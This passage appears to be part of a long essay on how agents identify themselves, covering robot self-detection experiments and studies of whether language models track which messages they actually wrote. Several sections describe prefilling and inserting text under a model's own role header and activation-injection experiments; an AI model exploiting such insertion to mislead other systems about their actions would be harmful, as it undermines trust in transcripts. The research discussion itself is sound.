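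Operating systems do give each running process a number, which the process can get by calling a standard function. The call doesn't have to identify the process, because the operating system keeps track of which process is making it. This is another private line, and it doesn't depend on the recursion theorem.

The printed text alone doesn't even show whether it is the text of the program that printed it. An ordinary program that prints a stored copy of the quine above would output the same two lines, but they would be the text of a different program. The quine's output counts as *its own* text because of the output's relation to the program that produced it, and the quine doesn't represent that relation.

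### Which thing is the agent?

There is also a circle that would trouble the theorist even if A represented nothing about itself:

1. SELF refers to the agent whose outputs are under the control of states containing SELF.
2. An output is something that passes from inside the agent to outside it.
3. To tell inside from outside, one must already know which thing is the agent.

An obvious way to avoid circularity is to define an agent as a system that controls outputs that feed back to it. But at least three systems satisfy this definition when an operator at a console uses a robot arm to push a box around a table. She sends instructions to a controller, the controller sends current to a motor, and the motor turns the arm, which pushes the box. A camera films the box and sends the picture to both the controller and the operator's screen.

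| System | What it sends out | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | Current to the motor | A changed picture from the camera |
| Whole robot (controller, motor, arm and camera) | Pushes on the box, and pictures to the operator | Light from the moved box, and new instructions |
| Robot plus operator | Pushes on the box | Light from the moved box |

In each case, changing the output would change what comes back. If every causal link transmits differences, all 31 non-empty combinations of the five parts (2⁵ − 1) satisfy the definition. A chain of links runs from each part to every other, through the box where necessary, and every combination has a link leading out and a route leading back in. The motor satisfies the definition even by itself, because its turning changes the picture, which changes the current it receives.

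The earlier replies don't help here. The relation only has to hold, but it holds for 31 systems, so it doesn't single one out. The cable from the controller to the motor leads out of the controller but is entirely inside the other two systems in the table. The controller's program could obtain its own text by the recursion theorem, but that wouldn't determine whether the agent includes the arm.

The operator makes the difficulty worse. When the box moves, she says "I moved it", and the controller stores "SELF moved it". Her "I" clearly refers to her, but the feedback test gives the same 31 candidates for both symbols. The producer rule distinguishes them, since different parts of the loop produced the two tokens, but it doesn't settle whether the controller or the whole robot produced SELF. If the controller weighs 1 kilogram and the whole robot weighs 40, "SELF weighs 40 kilograms" is true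 only if SELF refers to the whole robot.

Picking the smallest or largest system that contains SELF and passes the test doesn't settle the question either. The smallest might be a single memory chip, which exchanges signals with the processor. The largest would include the operator and the manager who gives her instructions.

Ismael offers a more promising criterion. A *self-governing* system pools information from its parts and uses it to make decisions aimed at the good of the whole, as a company or a country can. A termite colony is not self-governing, because its order emerges from the behaviour of many insects without any central control. The criterion also excludes the motor, which makes no decisions. If the controller weighs the speed of a job against heat in the motor and wear on the arm, it seems to be deciding for the whole robot, which is the answer most engineers would want.

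But the appeal to "the good of the whole" is still partly circular. Suppose the program also gives weight to keeping the box undamaged. The box then matters to the decision just as the motor does, though nobody thinks it is part of the agent. Saying that the program protects the motor for the agent's own sake and the box for the customer's would assume the agent's boundary, which is what the account has to explain. A better distinction is that the box supplies no information to the program and carries out none of its commands. A box with a weight sensor and a motorised lid would do both, and perhaps it should count as part of the agent while it is connected.

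Ismael also allows agents to contain other agents. A court can hold an opinion that some of its judges reject, and when its spokesperson announces the decision, the opinion belongs to the court and not to any one judge. Similarly, the operator and robot together might be an agent while the operator remains one too. Several of the candidates could then be genuine agents, which leaves the question of which one SELF stands for. A court has rules about who speaks for it, but for a controller the only evidence is what its designers intended and how its program uses the symbol, unless one of the formal tests for agent boundaries can settle the question from the causal structure alone.

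## Robots and game players that find themselves by contingency

A robot that sees several moving arms can find out which one is its own by repeatedly running its motors at random and watching what moves when they run. This method relies on *contingency*, the statistical dependence of a sensed event on the agent's own command, often at a characteristic delay. Such robots seem to answer the circularity objection, since they pick out their own movements without first referring to themselves, but whether they do answer it depends on what their designers gave them at the start.

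### Commands and their copies

Engineers and physiologists call the signals that go out to motors or muscles *efferent* and the signals that come in from the senses *afferent*. A robot can use an efference copy, its internal copy of a command, as follows:

1. The controller sends a command to the motors and keeps a copy.
2. A *forward model*, which the robot has learned from earlier movements, uses the copy to predict what the sensors will report.
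3. The program subtracts the prediction from the actual report.
4. If the difference is small, the program attributes the change to the robot's own movement. If the difference is large, it attributes at least part of the change to something else.

People seem to do something similar. When someone looks from one side of a room to the other, the image sweeps across her retinas, but the room appears to stay still. The usual explanation is that her brain has a copy of the command to her eye muscles and uses it to correct for the shift. If she gently presses the corner of her eye, her brain has no such command to use, and the room seems to move.

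*Robot self/other distinction* (Lanillos, Pages and Cheng, 2020) discusses a psychological version of this idea, the *comparator model*. According to this model, people feel that they have produced an effect when it matches their prediction. Critics think that a match isn't enough, and that people must also detect contingency and infer causes. Their objection seems fair, because people can predict many events they don't cause, such as the next tick of a clock.

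Infants can learn a good deal about themselves from timing alone. In *Self-detection in robots*, Stoytchev (2011) describes work by the psychologist John S. Watson, who found that three-month-olds can learn to treat an event as something they caused only if it follows a motor command within a short time window. In another experiment, Flom and Bahrick put socks with luminous dots on five-month-olds and showed them only the dots, not the legs, on a television screen. The infants could tell a live display of their own legs from a recording of another infant's.

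### The mirror test

Gordon Gallup introduced the best-known test of self-recognition in 1970. He gave chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror, then put red dye on an eyebrow and an ear while they were unconscious. When they next saw their reflections, they used the mirror to reach for the marks on their own heads. Beulah Amsterdam independently devised a version for infants, using a spot of rouge beside the nose. Children pass it at around 20 months. Orangutans, dolphins and magpies have also passed some version of the test, as has one of three Asian elephants tested. Lanillos and colleagues also list the cleaner wrasse, a small fish.

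Psychologists disagree about what passing the mirror test requires. Gallup connected it with social understanding, arguing that the animal needs some idea of how it looks to others. Robert Mitchell proposed in 1997 that the animal only has to match the movements it feels with the movements it sees.

In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) divide the test into three stages. The subject has to recognise itself in the mirror, notice the mark, and reach for it. They point out that an animal might reach for its forehead without recognising itself, because it takes the reflection for another animal with a mark and checks whether it has one too.

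Hoffmann and colleagues built the second and third stages into two small Nao humanoid robots. On the first robot, a neural network learned from 800 mirror images what the robot's face normally looks like. When the experimenters stuck a coloured note on the face, the program located it by finding the region that the network predicted worst. A second network converted the note's position in the image into joint angles for the arm. It had learned to do this from examples where the experimenters moved the arm by hand to different parts of the face. Both robots reached for the notes, but Hoffmann and colleagues assumed the first stage rather than building it. If they had replaced the mirror with a window and put an identical marked robot behind it in the same pose, the Nao would presumably still have reached for its own face.

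### Three models for each object

An earlier study of the first stage, *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007), used Nico, a humanoid robot with a head, upper body and arm proportioned like a one-year-old's. Using a camera in Nico's right eye, a program tracked the objects that had moved since the experiment began. About nine times a second, it recorded whether each object was moving and whether Nico's motors were running. The motor record came from sensors in the motors, so it was a report of movement and not strictly an efference copy. The program ignored the objects' shape, colour, speed and direction.

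Let *m* mean that an object is moving and φ that Nico's motors are running. The program compared three models of each object:

- An *inanimate* object appears to move at random, with probability P(*r*) at each step, whatever the motors are doing.
- *Self* moves with probability P(*m*|φ) when Nico's motors are running and P(*m*|¬φ) when they are not.
- An *animate other* follows the same two probabilities, but they depend on its own motors, which Nico can't observe.

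The likelihood of a model is the probability, under that model, of what the camera recorded. For "self", this is the product over all steps of P(*M*ₜ|Φₜ), where *M*ₜ is whether the object moved at step *t* and Φₜ is whether Nico's motors were running. For "inanimate", it is the product of a factor of P(*r*) for each step with movement and 1 − P(*r*) for each step without.

The "animate other" model takes more work, because the program has to consider every way in which the other agent's motors might have been on or off. It keeps two running numbers, *a*ₜ(on) and *a*ₜ(off). Each is the joint probability of everything seen up to step *t* and of the other's motors being in that state. At each step the program updates them by

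*a*ₜ₊₁(*j*) = P(*M*ₜ₊₁|*j*) × Σᵢ P(*j*|*i*) *a*ₜ(*i*),

where P(*j*|*i*) is the chance of going from motor state *i* to motor state *j*. The two numbers add up to the likelihood.

Finally, the program multiplies each likelihood by a prior probability (0.8 for inanimate, 0.1 for self and 0.1 for animate other) and scales the results to add up to 1.

### Four minutes of learning

Gold and Scassellati gave Nico uninformative starting values for these probabilities. They set P(*r*), P(*m*|φ) and P(*m*|¬φ) all to 0.5, and gave these guesses the weight of 30 observations, about three seconds of data. The robot then watched its arm for four minutes while making a sweeping gesture about every five seconds. There was no mirror, and nobody told the program which object was the arm. Light fixtures and students passing in the hall were distractions.

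To learn how its own arm moves, the program apparently has to know already which object is the arm. Gold and Scassellati avoid this difficulty by counting every object, but giving more weight to those that are more likely to be self. If *pᵢₜ* is the current probability that object *i* is self, then

P(*m*|φ) = Σ *pᵢₜ* *Mᵢₜ* Φₜ / Σ *pᵢₜ* Φₜ,

where both sums run over all objects and steps. With every value at 0.5, the three models fit each object equally well, so at first all objects have the same weight. But the arm moves mainly when the motors run, and the other objects don't, so the pooled count for P(*m*|φ) rises above the one for P(*m*|¬φ). The "self" model then fits the arm slightly better than it fits a light fixture. This gives the arm more weight in the next count, and the difference grows.

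After four minutes, the average values were about 0.73 for P(*m*|φ), 0.11 for P(*m*|¬φ) and 0.020 for P(*r*). The "animate other" model used the same first two values, with switching probabilities based on how often Nico's motors had started and stopped.

Gold and Scassellati then froze the values and put Nico in front of a mirror. The program classified the reflection as self after one complete movement of the arm. Next, Gold sat in front of the robot for two minutes, checking his watch, drinking from a bottle and juggling, and the program classified him as an animate other. Gold and Scassellati repeated the whole procedure 20 times, resetting every value to 0.5 before each run, and the program classified both the reflection and Gold correctly every time.

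The evidence builds up quickly, as a short example shows. Suppose Nico's motors run for two steps and then stop for two, and an object moves only while they run. Suppose also, as in Gold and Scassellati's program, that another agent is equally likely to start in motion or at rest and has a 0.1 chance of switching at each step. The pair (*a*(on), *a*(off)) then goes from (0.365, 0.055) to (0.244, 0.009), (0.060, 0.029) and (0.015, 0.029), which gives a likelihood of 0.044.

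| Model | Likelihood | Prior | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.73² × 0.89² ≈ 0.422 | 0.1 | 0.0422 | 90% |
| Animate other | 0.044 | 0.1 | 0.0044 | 9% |
| Inanimate | 0.02² × 0.98² ≈ 0.0004 | 0.8 | 0.0003 | 1% |

"Self" comes out more probable than "inanimate", even though its prior is only an eighth as large, because a lifeless object would rarely move twice in a row. It is also more probable than "animate other", because another agent would have had to start and stop at the right moments by luck.

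If the object copies Nico one step late, it is motionless at the first step, moves at the second and third, and is motionless again at the fourth. The same calculation then gives 59% for animate other, 35% for self and 6% for inanimate. A delay of one step, about a ninth of a second, is enough to change which category is most probable, though not yet enough for a confident classification.

### Learning the delay

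Nico's confidence dipped a little whenever its arm started to move, probably because the motors needed time to reach a speed that the camera could detect. Stoytchev's robot used this kind of lag to detect itself. The robot was an industrial arm with six coloured markers between shoulder and wrist. It issued 500 random commands over about 45 minutes, which roboticists call *motor babbling*. Whenever a marker started to move, the program measured the time since the last command and added it to a histogram. It then averaged the delays around the highest peak.

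| What was in view | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| The robot alone (two recordings) | 1.03 s and 1.04 s |
| The robot and a second robot making unrelated movements | 1.03 s |
| The robot and six still markers on the wall | 1.04 s |
| The robot and a second robot copying it 0.66 s late | 1.36 s |

Stoytchev had only one robot, so he made the "second" one by pasting other footage of the same arm into the picture. When the second robot's movements were unrelated to the first's, they were spread evenly over the histogram of delays and didn't shift the peak. When the second robot copied the first, it produced a second peak, and the program estimated a delay between the two peaks, which was wrong for both robots.

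To classify a marker, the program counts a movement as contingent if it starts within 25% of the expected delay. With a delay of 1.035 seconds, this means between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after a command. For each marker it then computes two numbers, which Stoytchev took from Watson:

- necessity index = contingent movements ÷ commands
- sufficiency index = contingent movements ÷ all movements of the marker

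A marker counts as "self" if both indexes are above 0.75. For example, suppose the robot gives two commands and a marker moves after each at the right delay, but also moves twice at other times. Its necessity index is 2/2 and its sufficiency index is 2/4, so it counts as "other". These values follow the formulas Stoytchev used, although his descriptions in words swap the two indexes.

The rule needed a correction for the robot's own shoulder. Each command moved some combination of three joints, but the shoulder markers moved for only four of the seven combinations, so their necessity index was too low. Stoytchev therefore calculated the index separately for each combination and required it to exceed 0.75 for at least one combination.

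With this change, the program classified all 12 markers correctly in the test with unrelated movements. The robot's own markers scored at least 0.90 on both indexes, and none of the second robot's markers scored above 0.23 on either. In the test with the copying robot, that robot's markers all scored below 0.06, but Stoytchev had set the delay to 1.035 seconds by hand. If the program had used the 1.36 seconds that it learned with the copying robot in view, its window would have run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, just wide enough to include the typical delays of both the robot (about 1.03 seconds) and its imitator (about 1.69 seconds).

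In the last experiment, a second camera filmed the arm, and a television in the robot's view showed the picture live. The program classified five of the six markers on the screen as self. It failed with the yellow one, which was hard to distinguish from the wall on screen.

Stoytchev argues that his two indexes capture causes, whereas earlier methods used only probabilities. This claim seems too strong, since by his own account each index estimates a conditional probability, either of a movement given a command or of a command given a movement. The indexes are good evidence of causation because the program chose its commands at random. Such commands are unlikely to match the timing of anyone else's movements, so a movement that reliably follows them is probably their effect.

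### Recognition by prediction

Lanillos and colleagues used a forward model instead of a fixed delay. Their humanoid robot, TIAGo, waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror, with random pauses of up to three seconds. For up to 20 seconds, a neural network learned to use the angles of the arm's seven joints to predict where the hand would appear in the image. A second network had learned earlier, without a mirror, which patterns of motion in the image go with the robot's left and right movements.

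At each step the program added ln *p*(*e*) + ln *p*(*c*) to a running score. The error *e* is the difference between where the hand appeared and where the first network predicted it, and *p*(*e*) is the model's probability density for an error of that size. *p*(*c*) is the second network's estimate of the probability that the robot's current action produced the motion. The score stays high as long as the predictions hold and falls sharply when one fails.

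The experimenters tested the robot ten times at each of ten positions in front of the mirror, and the program classified the reflection as self in all 100 runs. When a similar robot faced it and made the same movements with different pauses, the first network couldn't learn to predict them, and the program classified the other robot as not self. It also classified a person who tried to copy the robot's movements as not self.

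This method gives the robot more information than Nico had, because it predicts where the hand is as well as whether it moves. It also works from any angle, since the network learns the layout of the mirror. Its main weakness is that the program can follow only one moving object at a time, so in a busy warehouse it would first need some other way to divide the scene into objects.

### The perfect mimic

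Suppose an object, the mimic, moves exactly when Nico's mirror image would. All three of Nico's likelihoods depend only on the records of the object's movement and Nico's motors. These records are the same for the mimic and the mirror image, so the program must classify both the same way. In the four-step example, it would also give the mimic a 90% probability of being self, and longer observation would only raise that probability.

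The other two methods have the same problem. Stoytchev's program would accept any copy that reliably started moving less than about 0.26 seconds after the robot's own arm, because the copy's movements would still fall inside the window. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that their program would classify a perfectly synchronised robot as self. They add that people would also feel they were controlling an arm that always moved in step with their own commands.

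Stoytchev calls his own copying test a degenerate case because two independent robots have effectively no chance of making the same movements for long. That is reasonable for animals and truly independent robots, but computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, or *seed*. If warehouse robots A and B run the same program from the same seed and start together, they will make the same random movements at the same time, and each will classify the other's arm as its own. Taking the seed from something that differs between the robots, such as a serial number, prevents this. That value is the input *s* they needed to use their shared map.

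If a technician stopped A, a mimic that copies A would stop too, but one that moves in step by coincidence would not. A's commands control the copying mimic's arm, so contingency has detected control correctly. The mistake is inferring "this is me" from "this moves at my command", an inference that also fails for the foreman's driver. A broom fixed in A's gripper would also pass all these tests.

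A contingency test can also reject an image of the robot itself. Stoytchev's copying robot was footage of the classifying robot's own arm, played 20 frames late. Without the delay, the footage would have moved like a mirror image, and the program could not have rejected it by its timing. A person watching herself on a security monitor with a delay of two-thirds of a second can still recognise herself by her coat.

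Touch might help a robot tell itself from a mimic. When a robot touches its own arm, sensors in both the hand and the arm respond, whereas touching another robot's arm activates only the sensors in its hand. Stoytchev mentions a team of roboticists who used this *double touch* for self-detection. It would let A distinguish its own arm from a perfect mimic and from a reflection, provided that the arm's touch sensors send their signals to A's memory and not to B's. The method therefore relies on an input link that somebody has already installed.

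Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) propose a text-based mirror test in which a program must decide whether it is in contact with another agent, a mimicker or itself. A human judge can act as the mirror by pasting the program's replies back to it. The program can distinguish a mimicker from itself only if the mimicker makes mistakes or the program has information besides the text.

### Finding oneself in a game

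In a video game, a player has to find out which figure on the screen her keys control, and the figure usually looks nothing like her. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues describe a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a place and time, plus a tag that marks this representation as the agent. They call working out where the tag belongs *self-orienting*.

*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) introduces several games in which a player must identify herself among a set of candidates to play well. The 124 people tested were nearly optimal. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, were far from optimal, even though they excel at much more complex video games. One possible reason is that in many ordinary games the player's figure looks the same every time, so an algorithm can learn what to do with that figure without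 finding out which one it controls.

In a simple game, four identical squares each move one space up, down, left or right per turn. One follows the player's key and the other three move at random. Each random square has a ¼ chance of matching a key press, so after one press the chance that only the player's square has matched is (¾)³, or 42%. After three presses, the chance that only hers has matched every time is (63/64)³, or 95%. She can therefore find herself in a few moves by tracking which squares have matched every press. If she instead learns which square was hers last time, she has to start again whenever the game puts her somewhere else.

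In *The computational self*, Paul calls this task "the avatar problem" when it arises in first-person games. She proposes that people solve the same problem in ordinary life when they match what they see and feel with representations of themselves from the outside, as Perry eventually did in the supermarket.

Some newer systems reason explicitly about which object they control. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares reasoning models with people learning games, gives an example where a model considers whether it is the green object or the dark blue one. It then chooses "up", looks at the result and concludes that the dark blue object is the player's character. This is the same experiment as Nico's, with a single trial instead of four minutes of data. One example doesn't show how often such models succeed, and a single move could mislead a model if other objects were also moving.

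Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, gave eight vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, control of a simulated body. Each model had to go to the cube that matched its body's colour, which it couldn't see directly. In the basic condition the room contained a mirror, but nothing identified it as a mirror. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in about 90% of runs, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71%, Gemma4 26B in 57% and Ministral 3 14B in 10%. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view before its decision in every run, so its errors didn't come from failing to find the mirror.

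The models' statements about themselves did not reliably reflect what they had seen. In 62% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its body before any mirror evidence was in view, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in 57%.

A model can succeed in the basic condition without using contingency. If it recognises the mirror as a mirror, it can infer that the body facing it is its own without testing whether that body moves when it does. Another condition, closer to the robot experiments, adds one to six other agents, visible both directly and in the mirror, and the model must find the reflection that its own actions control. But some of these agents may have the same colour as the model's body, and a model that picks one of their reflections will still go to the right cube.

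### What the robot already has

Nico never had to find out which motors were its own, because the record of when the motors ran came from sensors in its arm, through wiring its builders had installed. Stoytchev's program likewise used a list of the commands it had sent, and TIAGo's program used the angles of TIAGo's joints.

Suppose a technician runs Nico's program on A but connects it to the sensors in B's motors. Both robots move their arms at random, each with its own seed. B's arm will move when the sensors register motor activity, so A's program will classify B's arm as self and A's arm as an animate other. The program calculates correctly, but, as with the crossed joint sensors, an engineer would say that A had mistaken B's arm for its own.

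It is also doubtful that Nico's label "self" is a self-symbol at all. Gold and Scassellati say that their program treats the arm and its reflection as two instances of one "self" category. A self-symbol stands for one agent, but this label works more like the description "thing that moves when the motors run", which can apply to any number of things, including a perfect mimic. The label also doesn't affect what Nico does. The arm makes the same random gestures however the program labels a region, and the program only colours the region white on a display. In this respect Nico is like the monitoring station before it had a fan.

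A robot that acted on such a label would need to treat the arm and the reflection differently. If A stored the positions of both under SELF, it would have one recorded location at bay 4 and another somewhere behind the mirror, and its route planner could not use both. Gold and Scassellati suggest that the hardest thing to reproduce in a robot may be the human understanding that a reflection is only an image of oneself. A robot can't get this understanding from contingency, because the reflection and the arm move together. Lanillos and colleagues quote James Anderson and Gallup's warning that a robot engineered to show features of self-recognition needn't work by the same mechanism as an animal.

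These limits matter less if the task is to keep an existing self-symbol up to date. Stoytchev suggests that self-detection could help robots that change their tools or even their bodies. Suppose technicians replace A's grey arm with a blue one. A then babbles for a few minutes, finds that the blue arm moves at its commands, and stores "SELF has a blue arm". The stored sentence is true because of what the technicians did, and it would have been true even if A had stored it before moving. If A picks B's arm by mistake after too few movements, more babbling will usually correct the entry.

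## Whether language models track what they caused or how it is labelled

A chat model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has a less secure record of its actions than Nico's program had, because its record is the text of the conversation, which people can also write in.

### A transcript that others can write in

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The program around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, runs a conversation as follows:

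1. The harness joins all the messages so far into one long text. It puts a *role header* before each message: System for the developer's instructions, User for the person, and Assistant for the model.
2. It adds an Assistant header with nothing after it.
3. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
4. The harness picks a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.
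5. The model processes the longer text, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reply is complete.

The model's output therefore comes back to it as input, under a header that assigns it to the Assistant. But the harness can put any text after an Assistant header, even text the model didn't produce. Developers do this when they *prefill* a reply by writing its opening words themselves. A message's *role label* is the header above it, and its *causal origin* is whatever produced its words. The two usually match, but nothing in the text guarantees that they do.

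The model can't directly detect what caused a token. In the usual design, its internal state after the *i*th token is *h*ᵢ = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ), where *x*₁ to *x*ᵢ are the tokens so far and *F* depends on the model's weights. *F* has no input for who chose the tokens. If an engineer inserts the same word the harness would have picked, the model's later states are the same, apart from rounding, as if the model had produced the word itself. Nico similarly could not tell a perfect mimic from its own reflection. A model can still use evidence of a token's origin, such as the header, the style of the text, or how likely the model would have been to choose those words.

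### One text under three headers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text under different labels. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions without words such as "I" or "you", and put each one in an Assistant, a User and a System message. They tested 25 open-weight models, so they could measure internal states as well as answers.

At each layer of the network, let *D*_AU be the distance between the internal states for the Assistant and User versions of a text, and define *D*_AS and *D*_US in the same way. Li and colleagues calculated

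*R*_A = *D*_US / ½(*D*_AU + *D*_AS).

This ratio is small when the User and System versions are close together and the Assistant version is far from both. After the first layer of the model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.26, so the Assistant version was about four times as far from the other two as they were from each other. A layer carries the mark if *R*_A is smaller than the same ratios for User and System in at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model has what Li and colleagues call a *self-index* if some layer beyond the first third of the network carries the mark, either on the message itself or where the reply begins. Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index.

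They then asked each model whether the previous message came from "you", the user or the system. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" for Assistant messages at a rate at least 0.10 higher than for either user or system messages. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. All seven models that recognised their own messages had the mark. Six more had the mark but did not recognise their own messages, and twelve had neither.

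If the two were unrelated, the chance that all seven would fall among the 13 marked models would be C(13, 7)/C(25, 7) = 1,716/480,700, or about 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer, so it somewhat overstates the evidence. The pattern held again in 17 models when the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

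Li and colleagues call this recognition "self-reference", but in the terms used for the warehouse robots, it is identification, because it concerns whether the model can pick out its own messages, not what makes its "I" refer to the model.

### Removing and installing the mark

Li and colleagues edited the mark to test whether recognition depends on it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the states for the Assistant and User versions of a message differed most. *Removal* gave an Assistant message the User version's values along those directions and changed nothing else. *Installation* gave a User message the Assistant version's values in the same way. They tested six models, one both with and without written reasoning.

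| Model | Rate of "you" for Assistant / User messages | Share of the gap closed by removal | Share of the gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% |
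| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% |

(Above 100%, the edit moved the answers past the rate for the other role.)

Removal worked in every model, but installation had very little effect on GLM-5.3-Flash, closing only 21% of the gap even with 64 directions per layer. The last three models also had less recognition to remove. EXAONE, for example, answered "you" for only about a quarter of its Assistant messages. In MiMo, changing eight random directions closed 36% of the gap, so MiMo's result is less specific to the mark. After the edits, every model still answered at least 93% of questions correctly, both about the message's content and about simple arithmetic.

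Li and colleagues used a number-guessing game to test whether the mark matters when nobody asks who wrote what. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other guesses it. The writer of one message says they are the setter. If that message has an Assistant header, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if it has a User header, the model should guess. They edited the mark only in models that could already play correctly, which excluded MiMo and EXAONE.

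Removing the mark made gpt-oss-120b give up the setter's role in every game, but installing it made the model take the role in only 20% of games. With gpt-oss-20b, both edits changed the role in more than a third of games. Removing the mark had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, which kept acting as the setter in every game, while installing it changed the model's role in 5% or 25% of games, depending on the instructions. No edit moved a role in the wrong direction. The mark therefore influences behaviour, but Qwen must have had some other way to tell whose message it was, possibly the role header, which the edits never touched.

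Another control shows that the relevant label can be superficial. Qwen3.8-27B's standard format adds an empty reasoning block to each Assistant message. When Li and colleagues left out this block but kept the role word, and the model answered without reasoning, its probability of "you" for Assistant messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When it reasoned first, it still answered "you" for 63% of them.

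### A label that can be wrong

Li and colleagues point out that the model need not have generated the text that appears in its own role. In their test it hadn't, because they gave every model the same set of texts. They counted "you" as the correct answer, so when Qwen3.8-27B gave that answer, they marked it correct for claiming a message it had not written.

They defend their definition by arguing that a deployed model has to rely on the source the conversation assigns, because its context is its record of what it wrote. This is reasonable for most purposes, since harnesses usually label messages correctly. But the mark follows the assigned label, so it is evidence of causal origin only as long as the harness labels messages correctly. Similarly, a joint sensor provides evidence about robot A only while its cable runs to A's controller.

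The difference also matters for reference. Suppose "I" in a model's output stood for whoever wrote the messages under the Assistant header. Then if an operator inserted a message and the model said "I wrote that", it would be right. It seems more natural to say that the operator has misled the model about what it did, and this is possible only if the header doesn't fix what "I" stands for. (Which of the many running copies of a model the word picks out is a further question.)

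### Disowning an inserted word

Some models disown text placed under their own header. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested this on the company's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that word. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

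A model could reach this answer by working out from scratch what it would have said, or by consulting its earlier internal states for what it had been about to say. To test the second possibility, Lindsey used *concept injection*, which adds a pattern of activity associated with a concept to the model's internal states. When he injected "bread" into the states for the sentence before the inserted reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect.

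This is good evidence that the answer depends on the model's earlier states, but not that the model tracks who chose the word, because Lindsey chose it every time. The model apparently checks whether the word fits what it was about to output, much as a robot compares an efference copy with its sensor readings. It can therefore classify an inserted word as its own if the word fits.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but inserted words about haggis at the start of its answer. The model usually reported that someone had started its answer. The researchers then replaced its stored states for the user's request with states from a request to describe haggis. They made this swap after the answer was complete, so the answer itself did not change. Before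 the swap, the probability that the model reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. After it, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite swap made the model report insertions that had not happened.

Asvin G. and Lindsey think the model compares its answer with a stored intention. A less interesting explanation is that it compares the answer with what the user seems to have asked. A reply about haggis is odd if the user asked for any food, but appropriate if the user asked about haggis. Either way, the model's report depends on how well its later words fit earlier states.

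### Critics of the introspection experiments

Most of the criticism of Lindsey's work concerns another of his experiments, in which he injected a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials where only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it it was obsessed with the subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

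In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the injection result in two larger open models and found that the models often detected an injection without correctly identifying its content. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. In trials without injection, a concept word inserted into an earlier reply never led either model to report an injected thought.

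Neither study repeated the experiment with inserted replies. A general ability to detect unusual states can't fully explain that experiment, because the result depended on whether the injected concept matched the inserted word. But sensitivity to words that don't fit the context could explain it. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" fit better, so the model would be less likely to disown it.

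Other tests also suggest that models rely on a text's style and its fit with their preferences. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions that each model answered consistently. The researchers then inserted text supporting the opposite choice into the model's replies. When asked whether any of its earlier text was foreign, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never labelled a genuine reply as foreign. Anthropic's models were much better at detecting inserted reasoning when it was rewritten in another model's style. Contradicting a model's preference had more effect than changing the style on whether the model returned to its usual answer.

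On longer transcripts, the results depended on the kind of material. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding work from other models' but did little better than chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 was also more likely to claim coding attempts as its own when they had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied having written most of its own successful attempts. Wang and colleagues also found that their test software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue to authorship. Removing the tags substantially changed the results. A model that relies on such clues is using evidence of who wrote the text, but some of that evidence is poor.

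### Recognising one's own writing

If models could recognise their own style, they would have a way to track origin without any header. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested this with Python programs that five commercial models had written. The programs appeared as material in a question, not as the model's earlier replies. A model that saw one program at a time and had to say whether it had written it scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. (These scores average the success rates on the model's own programs and on other models' programs.)

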